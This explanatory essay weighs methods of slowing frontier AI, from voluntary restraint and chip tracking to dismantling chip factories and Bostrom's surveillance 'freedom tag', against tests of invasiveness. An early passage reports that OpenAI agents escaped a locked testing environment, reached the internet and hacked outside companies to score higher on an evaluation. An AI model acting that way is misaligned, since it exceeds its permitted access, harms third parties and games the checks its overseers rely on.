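# Ways to slow AI progress, from hardware limits to surveillance, and how to weigh their costs

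## What slowing AI means and what makes a method invasive

Slowing AI means deliberately limiting how fast AI systems become more capable, so that safety research, law and public institutions have time to keep up. The concern is mostly with frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, and with the superintelligence that may follow them, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. People who favour slowing mainly fear that companies will build such systems before anyone knows how to keep them under human control. The methods range from a company choosing to wait to a state watching its whole population. They differ in how much time they could gain and in how far they would reduce liberty and privacy and concentrate power.

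Slowing AI became a practical policy question in 2026, largely for two reasons given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. Amodei says this accelerated drastically in about the summer of 2026. The second is an incident at OpenAI, which revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Company leaders and more than a thousand employees then called for ways to slow development, but nobody had a ready method. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that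 the industry had not even agreed whether "paced" development would mean a ceiling on capabilities, a rule about compute, or a different split of resources between running current models and building new ones.

### What drives AI progress, and why compute is the easiest part to limit

AI progress has four main inputs. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability. Data is what a model learns from. Researchers supply ideas and run experiments, and AI systems now do some of that work.

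Developers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more money on more chips. As developers increase compute, data and model size, a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve. But particular skills can still appear abruptly, which is one reason a FLOP limit only roughly limits what a model can do.

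Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Two years at that rate would cut the requirement to an eighth. Algorithmic progress would continue under a freeze on chips, though probably more slowly if researchers were short of compute for experiments.

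Most proposals nevertheless target compute, because the other inputs are much harder to control. A large data centre is an industrial site with heavy power and cooling equipment, so outsiders can find it. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published method. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are also easier to measure than researchers' talent, because an inspector can count them and look up their performance. Rights to privacy, free association and free thought properly limit attempts to govern people.

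Chips also have an unusually narrow supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of advanced chips. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in April 2026 that they can cost $300 million each, and that ASML expected to ship 60 of its bestselling type that year, with capacity for 80 in 2027. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index. Nvidia, the American chip designer, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Even very rich buyers cannot expand this supply quickly. By October 2026, demand for lithography machines looked likely to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

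Ownership of AI chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of global AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. A government that wanted to know who could train a frontier model would therefore have only a few companies to check first.

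A search for data centres might still miss some. An owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial facility, and developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its machines are computing. To learn that, an inspector needs reports on how customers use the hardware, and compute governance begins to raise privacy questions when it requires these reports.

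### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Slowing AI means that development continues at a lower rate. A pause halts a defined activity, usually large training runs, until a set date or until a condition is met. Stopping halts it with no plan to resume. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing" to cover slower progress in general, shifting effort away from riskier work, and halting whole categories of work until people can be confident they are safe. Amodei's "pacing" is a mild version in which companies keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

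Carlsmith distinguishes two things any such arrangement may have to do: red-lighting, which stops further development, and green-lighting, which approves the next step once it is safe enough. Red-lighting alone is simpler, because inspectors mainly have to verify that nobody is training beyond the limit. Carlsmith doubts it would be enough, because a halt lasting decades would be hard to sustain and the time gained is most useful if researchers spend it making real AI systems safe. On this view, a good regime is closer to a series of checkpoints, with standards to meet at each new level of capability, than to one long pause.

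Gates, however, require someone to judge the developer's safety case, the documented argument that the system will not cause a catastrophe, before approving the next step. That may mean reading the developer's most valuable secrets. Within one country, a regulator can do this without building AI itself, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any. Between rival states it is far harder. If an American project had to show its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that the methods would leak, perhaps into a secret Chinese project. The more flexible regime is therefore also more invasive, which complicates any simple preference for mild pauses over hard stops.

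### Restraint by one actor and by many

Individual restraint doesn't require anyone else's agreement. A company that is ahead can use its lead to do safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A company can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Neither option restricts liberty much, since nobody has to police anyone. But a company can burn a lead only until the next competitor catches up, and dropping out leaves the danger from other companies in place.

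Collective restraint binds several actors through an agreement, a regulator or outside pressure. Carlsmith disputes the common assumption that it must fail because AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In an invented example with two countries, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if the first country rushes and builds superintelligence, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The first country has reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and winning may not be worth that. Both racing and mutual restraint can then be stable, and which one happens depends partly on what each side expects the other to do.

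The example's result depends heavily on its numbers. A government that puts the risk near zero will race regardless and may not want an agreement. But the example does show that two governments that both took the danger seriously might need mainly reassurance. In that case, verification, which means checking that each side keeps to the agreed limit, would matter more than punishment.

### The range of methods

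Public debate has focused more on whether to slow AI than on how to do it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* addresses the second question. The commonly discussed tools it cites, such as token taxes (charges on the text that models process), moratoriums on data centres and six-month training pauses, are mostly forms of ordinary regulation. The full range of methods is wider and can be ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

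| Method | How it slows AI | What overseers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary restraint | A company delays or forgoes a step by choice | Only what the company agrees to show |
| Ordinary regulation | The law requires tests, reports or approval before training or release | The developer's safety evidence |
| Limits on chip supply | Governments restrict the making or sale of AI chips, or of the machines that make them | Output and sales of a few manufacturers |
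| Chip tracking and data-centre monitoring | Owners show where their chips are and, in stricter versions, what they compute | Chip locations, and possibly workloads |
| Restrictions on research | The law forbids work on certain methods, or their publication | What researchers study, write and share |
| A single central project | One body takes over frontier development and everyone else stops | The project's own work, and any sign of rivals |
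| General surveillance | The state watches the population for forbidden AI work | Private communications and activities of everyone |

Invasiveness increases most between restricting hardware and restricting research. Carlsmith describes the monitoring needed for effective compute governance as already somewhat scary, and the apparatus needed to be highly confident that no illicit research is happening anywhere as much scarier. People can develop an algorithm without a factory, so looking for one means searching their notes, conversations and computers.

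Elsewhere the order is debatable. Closing chip factories could do more economic damage than tracking chips but require less knowledge of what people do with the chips. A central project might involve monitoring fewer people than a research ban, but it gives one body both control of the technology and the power to forbid it. The ranking can also change over time. David Krueger, in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, warns that if dangerous AI gets steadily cheaper to build, governments that delay acting on hardware may gradually move towards mass surveillance.

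### Five tests of invasiveness

A single scale from mild to severe hides differences of this kind. Five questions bring them out.

1. How many people must the overseer watch? It may be a few dozen companies, some thousands of researchers, or everyone with a computer.
2. What can the watcher see? The location of a chip gives away little about anyone. A record of what it computes may expose trade secrets and customers' data, and private messages expose a person's life.
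3. Who can order a halt? A company can halt its own work. A regulator whose orders a court can overturn holds more power over others, and an authority that answers to nobody holds the most.
4. Can a later government undo the measure? A rule with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. A demolished factory takes years to replace, and a surveillance agency may resist its own abolition.
5. What punishment falls on individuals? A fine on a company is a different matter from prison for a researcher who publishes a paper.

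A method is non-dystopian if it passes all five tests. Its overseers monitor organisations and equipment, not the general population, and see little beyond what they need to check compliance. The body that can halt work answers to courts and elected lawmakers, and a later government can end the arrangement. Individuals face punishment only for deliberate, serious breaches, and only after an ordinary trial. A method that fails one test has a real drawback and needs a strong justification. A method is dystopian when several failures reinforce one another, as when an unaccountable authority reads everyone's messages and no one can vote it out. The tests do not measure economic harm or lost medical benefits, so a method could pass them all and still be a bad idea.

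The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips stay in authorised places. In July 2026, it was due to go into the Senate's annual defence legislation, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The bill is meant to stop chips from reaching China unlawfully. That would not by itself slow American companies, but an agreement to limit AI would need similar knowledge of where chips are.

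The bill does well on the first test because it concerns exporters and holders of specialised hardware. It also does well on the second, at least initially. One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies to signals from servers at known locations, which limits how far away it can be and reveals nothing about its work. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, maintains that this protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. On the third test, the group quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. Congress could repeal the law, but the checking function might remain in chips already sold. People who wilfully smuggle chips already risk prison under US export law, and better tracking would mainly make them more likely to be caught.

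The bill therefore passes the tests as it stands, but it could lead to more invasive requirements. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Chip Security Act*, notes that officials would have a year to assess further measures, including workload verification, and could then require additional mechanisms. Workload verification reveals something about what a chip's users are doing, so requiring it would change the answer to the second test.

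Critics saw an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon" in Plan A, a broader proposal to let the United States and China both know where all the AI chips are, so that neither could secretly break a deal to regulate AI. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* is a response to these critics. A register of chip locations is far from a panopticon, a prison designed so that one guard can observe every inmate. The critics would have a stronger case against a version that also recorded what every chip was computing, and for whom.

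## The case for general surveillance and global governance

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains the best-known argument that the world might one day need something close to a real panopticon. The paper is about dangerous technology in general and mentions AI only in passing, but it sets out the conditions that would make it necessary to watch everyone, and frontier AI can be checked against them.

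### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent".

We may have been lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. The energy is cheap. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) estimates that electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000. If physicists had found in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, secrecy would have failed because other scientists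 would have made the same discovery. A ban on physics research would have left thousands of expelled students wondering what the secret was. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this history, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and face execution on the spot for possessing banned materials.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of humanity, or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

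1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose the act.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

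Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if governance stays as it is. A long history of safety is weak evidence for that view. Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its inhabitants would be safe until they learned enough chemistry to start one, which might then consume everything.

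### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| Type-2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |
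| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated actors would overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

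### Why the argument ends at policing and world governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing, and global governance. A halt to all invention is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Delaying particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones makes more sense, but if attack remains easier than defence, this only postpones the danger.

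Changing people's motives would do little to reduce Type-1 threats. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one willing user, a thousand or a million, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, halving the residual prevents disaster in about a tenth of cases, or about a twentieth if it spans six.

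That leaves policing, which deals with individuals, and global governance, which deals with states. Some threats would require both. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, any country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy.

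### The freedom tag

To show what intensive policing could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigator needs them. AI and human overseers monitor the officers.

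Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate based on equipment and staff costs. Bostrom thinks savings on police, courts and prisons might pay for the system if it worked as intended. That is a big assumption, because if the AI raised just one false alarm per person per year, officers would have to review about 22 million feeds a day.

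The scheme clearly fails the first two tests of invasiveness, since it monitors everybody and covers almost everything they do. A milder version would put tags only on people listed as "individuals of heightened concern".

### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

After Bostrom presented these ideas at the TED conference in April 2019, the technology site Futurism reported him as arguing that mass surveillance "will be necessary". The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran a similar headline, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, but in the article Bostrom objected that "this paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

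The paper argues that a general ability to survive any black ball would require extremely effective policing, supported by surveillance, and strong global governance. This is a reason to develop both, and it is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. But Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments, and mostly leaves the downsides aside without calling them weak. In the TED conversation, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Bostrom spoke of "huge downsides" and "massive risks" in both remedies. For synthetic biology, Bostrom favoured a much narrower approach in which four or five sites in the world might make DNA to order, instead of every laboratory owning a DNA synthesis machine. Governments would then have only a few places to control if they ever needed to.

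The misreading has some basis in the text. Bostrom tells readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general protection. He also argues that waiting for a visible threat could be fatal, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction with only hours or days of warning. States might therefore build the system early and keep it on standby. The argument also doesn't require the resulting order to be legitimate. Under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

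Bostrom's later paper on AI, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considers only the interests of people already alive. It concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. It also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

### When universal monitoring would be necessary

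The case for watching everyone depends on a chain of assumptions:

1. One attack, or a few hundred uncoordinated ones, could devastate civilisation.
2. Ordinary people could carry one out with materials that are already everywhere, so regulators have no supplier to control.
3. The method will spread or others will rediscover it, so secrecy fails.
4. Some of the people able to use it do not fear punishment, so deterrence fails.
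5. Preparations are quick and easy to hide, so inspectors who visit occasionally will miss them.
6. No affordable defence is available in time.

If any of these is false, a less invasive measure may be enough. For example, a scarce ingredient can be rationed, and inspectors can find a slow, conspicuous project. The watchers must also be able to tell an attack from innocent activity, and Bostrom says their ability to do so depends on the technology.

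The second and fifth assumptions do not hold for building frontier AI. Regulators can control the few chip suppliers, and inspectors can find a large data centre without seeing inside anyone's home. The fourth is doubtful too, because an AI company has staff, investors and assets that a government can threaten.

Bostrom's own classification supports this conclusion. In a footnote, he places a race to superintelligence under Type-2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. He doubts that watching citizens would help much with Type-2a threats, and thinks it could make them worse, since strong control at home has historically helped states wage war. The remedy is coordination among the powerful actors. For nuclear weapons, he suggests disarmament with inspections as intrusive as necessary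 to stop anyone from rearming. Inspection of data centres would be the nearest equivalent for AI, although some proposals go further and put all frontier development under a single authority.

Bostrom's argument also justifies suppressing only activities that almost everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. Training an AI model is not such an activity, so the argument does not justify a state using a panopticon to stop it.

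But once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download it and run it without the data centre that trained it. If such a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic pathogen, it could create a Type-1 vulnerability. The amateur would still need biological materials and equipment, so governments could start with the narrower steps that Bostrom recommends, such as background checks in certain laboratories and stricter customer checks by biotech suppliers. Training could also come to fit the assumptions if better algorithms eventually allowed dangerous AI to be built on ordinary hardware. Krueger warns that this could lead to a drift towards mass surveillance.

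### The main objections

One objection is that very few people want mass destruction. Most terrorists have political aims, so a government can sometimes bargain with them, and the people who want destruction for its own sake may be too few and too disorganised to achieve it. Bostrom replies that if just one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the world has about 8,000 of them, and civilisation could not survive if each destroyed a city. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom's argument is good for a weapon that anyone can make in a kitchen but much weaker for one that requires a data centre, because very few of those 8,000 people could get access to one.

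The objection that surveillance and global governance could lead to totalitarian rule is harder to answer, and Bostrom concedes much of it. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs unable to hide. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom counts mass killing by rulers as a possible Type-2a vulnerability. Today a ruler who killed much of the population would face revolt and economic collapse, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both constraints. Bostrom adds that the same technologies would often weaken a ruler's motive to kill, since the ruler would be secure and rich anyway.

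Bostrom's main reply is that designers could build in safeguards. Under "structured transparency", several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. But he acknowledges that even a well-run system could inspire copies without its safeguards. He also quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that home cameras used lawfully for years could later be controlled by people who would abuse them.

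Nielsen is more hopeful and proposes work on "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberties while detecting catastrophic threats. Nielsen notes that Apple knows far more about its users than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done them much less harm. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because Apple can't imprison anyone and the operators of a general surveillance system could. Nielsen leaves the design for later work and suspects that there are other solutions.

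Surveillance might also create the extremists it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so seems to justify more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but the main illustration is fictional and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect. Bostrom's paper does not answer this concern directly, but its arithmetic suggests a reply. If halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk only slightly, doubling it should increase the risk only slightly.

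Ćirković accepts that a panopticon could prove necessary if the world is unlucky enough, but he would first try to map which technologies lead to which, so that people could recognise a black ball before inventing it. Such a map would be very hard to make for most future inventions, but for frontier AI, governments already have much of it in what they know about the chip supply chain.

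## The case for cutting the supply of AI hardware

Many people who want to slow AI without monitoring the public would start with the factories that make AI chips. In April 2026, AI safety researcher David Krueger responded to a documentary that offered two futures, one in which the government spies on everyone and one in which terrorists kill billions of people with biological weapons. To avoid both, he proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the plants that make them. Nobody can train a frontier model on a home computer, so if the specialised chips are gone, the state has little reason to monitor what people do at home.

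Milder proposals would limit what the chips may compute, stop the industry from expanding, or block new data centres. Their effect would depend on how many chips the world already has and how fast it is adding more.

### The stock of compute and its growth

Analysts measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's total at more than 15 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held, the total had passed 35 million by December.

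The computing power that factories add each quarter is also rising. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

At these rates, the stock would still grow quickly after a moderate cut in production. The table below shows the effect of different production cuts, calculated from the 2.6-fold growth rate and ignoring chips that wear out.

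| Computing power of new AI chips over the next year | Growth in the world's stock |
|---|---|
| Continues on trend | About 160 per cent |
| Stays at the past year's level | About 62 per cent |
| Falls to half the past year's level | About 31 per cent |
| Falls by 95 per cent | About 3 per cent |
| Stops completely | None |

Even a complete stop to the supply of new AI chips would leave tens of millions of H100-equivalents running. To reduce the compute available to developers within a year or two, governments would have to remove existing chips or restrict their use.

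### Dismantling the supply chain

Krueger proposes that governments shut the plants that make advanced AI chips, stop much of the work of the companies that design them, and take existing chips out of service. Governments would compensate the companies and offer a generous price to anyone who handed over an unrecorded chip. The United States and China would first have to agree to the plan and to ways of checking on each other, and Krueger expects other countries to follow. He sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is so far ahead and is racing so hard.

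Krueger accepts that under this plan, governments might need to watch former industry workers in case they resumed their work in secret. This is far short of mass surveillance, but it would put thousands of engineers under suspicion because of their skills.

A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, proposed a more drastic version. The United States, its allies and China would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment used to build them. They would also disperse the teams so that the companies' collective knowledge disappeared. Dispersing the teams matters because, as Krueger points out, no single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip.

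The commenter's main reason is that agreements break down. If a deal only stops companies from training models, they can resume the day it collapses. The commenter estimates that if the factories were gone, rebuilding them and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the deal. The commenter also trusts officials more to control physical objects than to control research, and doubts that regulating research could slow progress by more than half.

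Another participant preferred to keep the industry but restrict its output heavily, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Both figures are personal guesses. The first also depends on the knowledge disappearing, which is hard to ensure while the engineers are alive and could be rehired.

Dismantling is designed to be hard to undo, so it fails the fourth test of invasiveness, which is whether a later government can reverse the measure. A future government that decided the danger had passed would still have to wait a decade or more for the chips.

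### Capping what chips may compute

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, would let companies keep their chips. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) proposed legal limits on the total computation that goes into a neural network and on the speed at which it runs. He proposed the speed limit partly because people cannot supervise a system that works far faster than they do.

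The plan has four stages:

1. The US government asks companies to stop all training runs above the limit.
2. It requires developers to register runs above one-hundredth of the limit. Chip makers must also ensure that large clusters need regular permission from a remote "custodian", usually the manufacturer, to keep computing.
3. The United States, China and other chip-making countries create a UN agency with the same oversight role.
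4. The agency and its member states agree on binding caps, and the agency can refuse permission to any system that exceeds them.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes starting caps of 10^27 FLOP for training an AI model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. Countries that host AI systems would impose the caps under an international agreement. The running cap is roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips, which would take about four months to reach the training cap. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre already had three times that computing power in June 2025. Under the caps, its owner could keep the whole site but could not devote all of it to one model.

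Aguirre calls the scheme "minimally invasive" because only a few large companies would have to comply. The custodian would receive usage figures but have no direct access to data or models. Consumers would barely notice the limit, since one of the best consumer graphics cards of 2023 would need about 100,000 years to reach the 2025 cap.

But whoever grants permission would gain great power over the economy. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", though he thinks this is much safer than nationalising the most powerful AI itself. So although the scheme does well on how many people the overseer must watch, it does less well on who can order a halt. Aguirre also expects the caps to catch smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve, and perhaps eventually single chips. Better algorithms might also force regulators to lower the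 caps.

### Freezing factories or chip designs

A freeze would let existing factories keep running but stop the industry from building more. The Dutch government could block exports of ASML's lithography machines, for example, and countries with chip plants could refuse permits for new ones. Chips already sold would face no new restrictions. But current output is already so large that the stock of computing power would still grow by about 62 per cent in the next year, even if factories produced no more than they did in the past year.

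Governments could also ban more powerful chip designs. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 per cent, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A freeze on designs would have prevented the rise in average power per chip, about a fifth, but not the increase in volume. A freeze would matter more over decades. Supporters argue that if chips stop improving, home computers may never become powerful enough to train dangerous AI, in which case governments would never have to choose between accepting that risk and policing every computer.

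*What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, asks what would happen if production of graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, fell by 95 per cent for a few years. The author imagines the heads of a few chip companies doing this voluntarily, against their own business interests, and thinks it might delay AI progress by a few months or a year. A reply points out that any company that broke ranks would profit enormously, and might be the one least interested in safety. A voluntary cut is therefore very unlikely to last, so governments would have to impose one on all the main producers at once.

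### Halting data-centre construction

The proposal with the most political support is a moratorium on new data centres, which would let existing centres keep their chips. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in the US Congress. According to Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress*, the aim is to stop all new data centres until comprehensive regulations are in place.

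In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was not under consideration as a House committee prepared to vote on energy legislation for data centres. By November, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reported that leading and incoming House Democrats were calling for one. Data centres had been a major issue in the midterm elections because of their effects on energy costs and the environment.

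Sanders has also warned that people could lose control of superintelligent AI, but much of the support comes from people worried about electricity bills and water. A law passed mainly to address those worries might end once companies supplied their own power, even if AI was no safer.

A US moratorium would cover the most important country. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But companies could build elsewhere and, unless the law forbade it, put better chips in existing buildings. If US capacity stayed constant while China's grew at the recent world rate of 2.6-fold a year, China would catch up in about two years. That assumption is pessimistic because China has trouble getting enough advanced chips. One of its largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing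 capacity of the largest American one.

### Who would pay

Chip companies would lose the most from dismantling. Under Aguirre's caps, they would keep selling hardware. He argues that AI chips are a fairly small part of the business for most of these companies, with Nvidia the main exception. He first wrote this in 2023, and AI chip sales have grown so much since then that it is probably true of fewer companies now.

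Taxpayers would have to fund any compensation. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the price of an H100 as $40,000. At that price, buying back 15 million would cost $600 billion, not including any payments for factories. The cost per unit of computing power could be lower, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but the stock of chips has also grown a great deal since January.

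Investors would lose money too. The commenter who proposed destroying the factories initially guessed that doing so would cause a stock market crash at most twice as large as Plan A's. Another participant thought the gap would be wider, because investors would lose much more from a century's delay to AI-driven growth than from a decade's. At a real interest rate of 3 per cent, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 74 cents today and one that arrives in a hundred is worth 5 cents, so the longer delay destroys almost four times as much value. The commenter then revised the guess, putting Plan A's initial crash at 30 to 50 per cent of the size of the crash from destroying the factories. Plan A begins with a full shutdown, and investors would not know whether it would end.

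How much users of AI would lose depends heavily on the method. A moratorium would leave today's services running, but they would become scarcer and more expensive as demand grew. Dismantling would take most of them away. The effects would reach beyond the leading AI companies, since Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top labs. Aguirre thinks users would lose surprisingly little under caps because many valuable systems are small. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. But *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost".

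Cutting the supply of AI hardware could make phones and computers cheaper or more expensive. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made the memory chips they also need scarce, so a moratorium on data centres, or a ban on making AI chips, would probably make phones cheaper by freeing memory for them. Closing the chip factories could raise prices instead, because TSMC and the memory makers also supply the phone industry. Krueger says consumers would give up little besides AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. That may be true of their quality, but people still need to replace broken ones, and Krueger does not specify which production lines would stay open.

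Consumer devices might eventually need limits too. The Astral Codex Ten post cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Nobody could do that secretly today. Plan A suggests limiting production of consumer hardware through tradable permits, or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. At current growth rates, it would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

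### A hidden stock of chips

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that it could make secret projects more dangerous. Under Plan A, legal data centres keep growing, so a secret project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage. The same project could be decisive if everyone else had destroyed their chips. Its researchers might spend a decade improving their algorithms while governments argued about how to restart AI safely, and then be only a few years from superintelligence.

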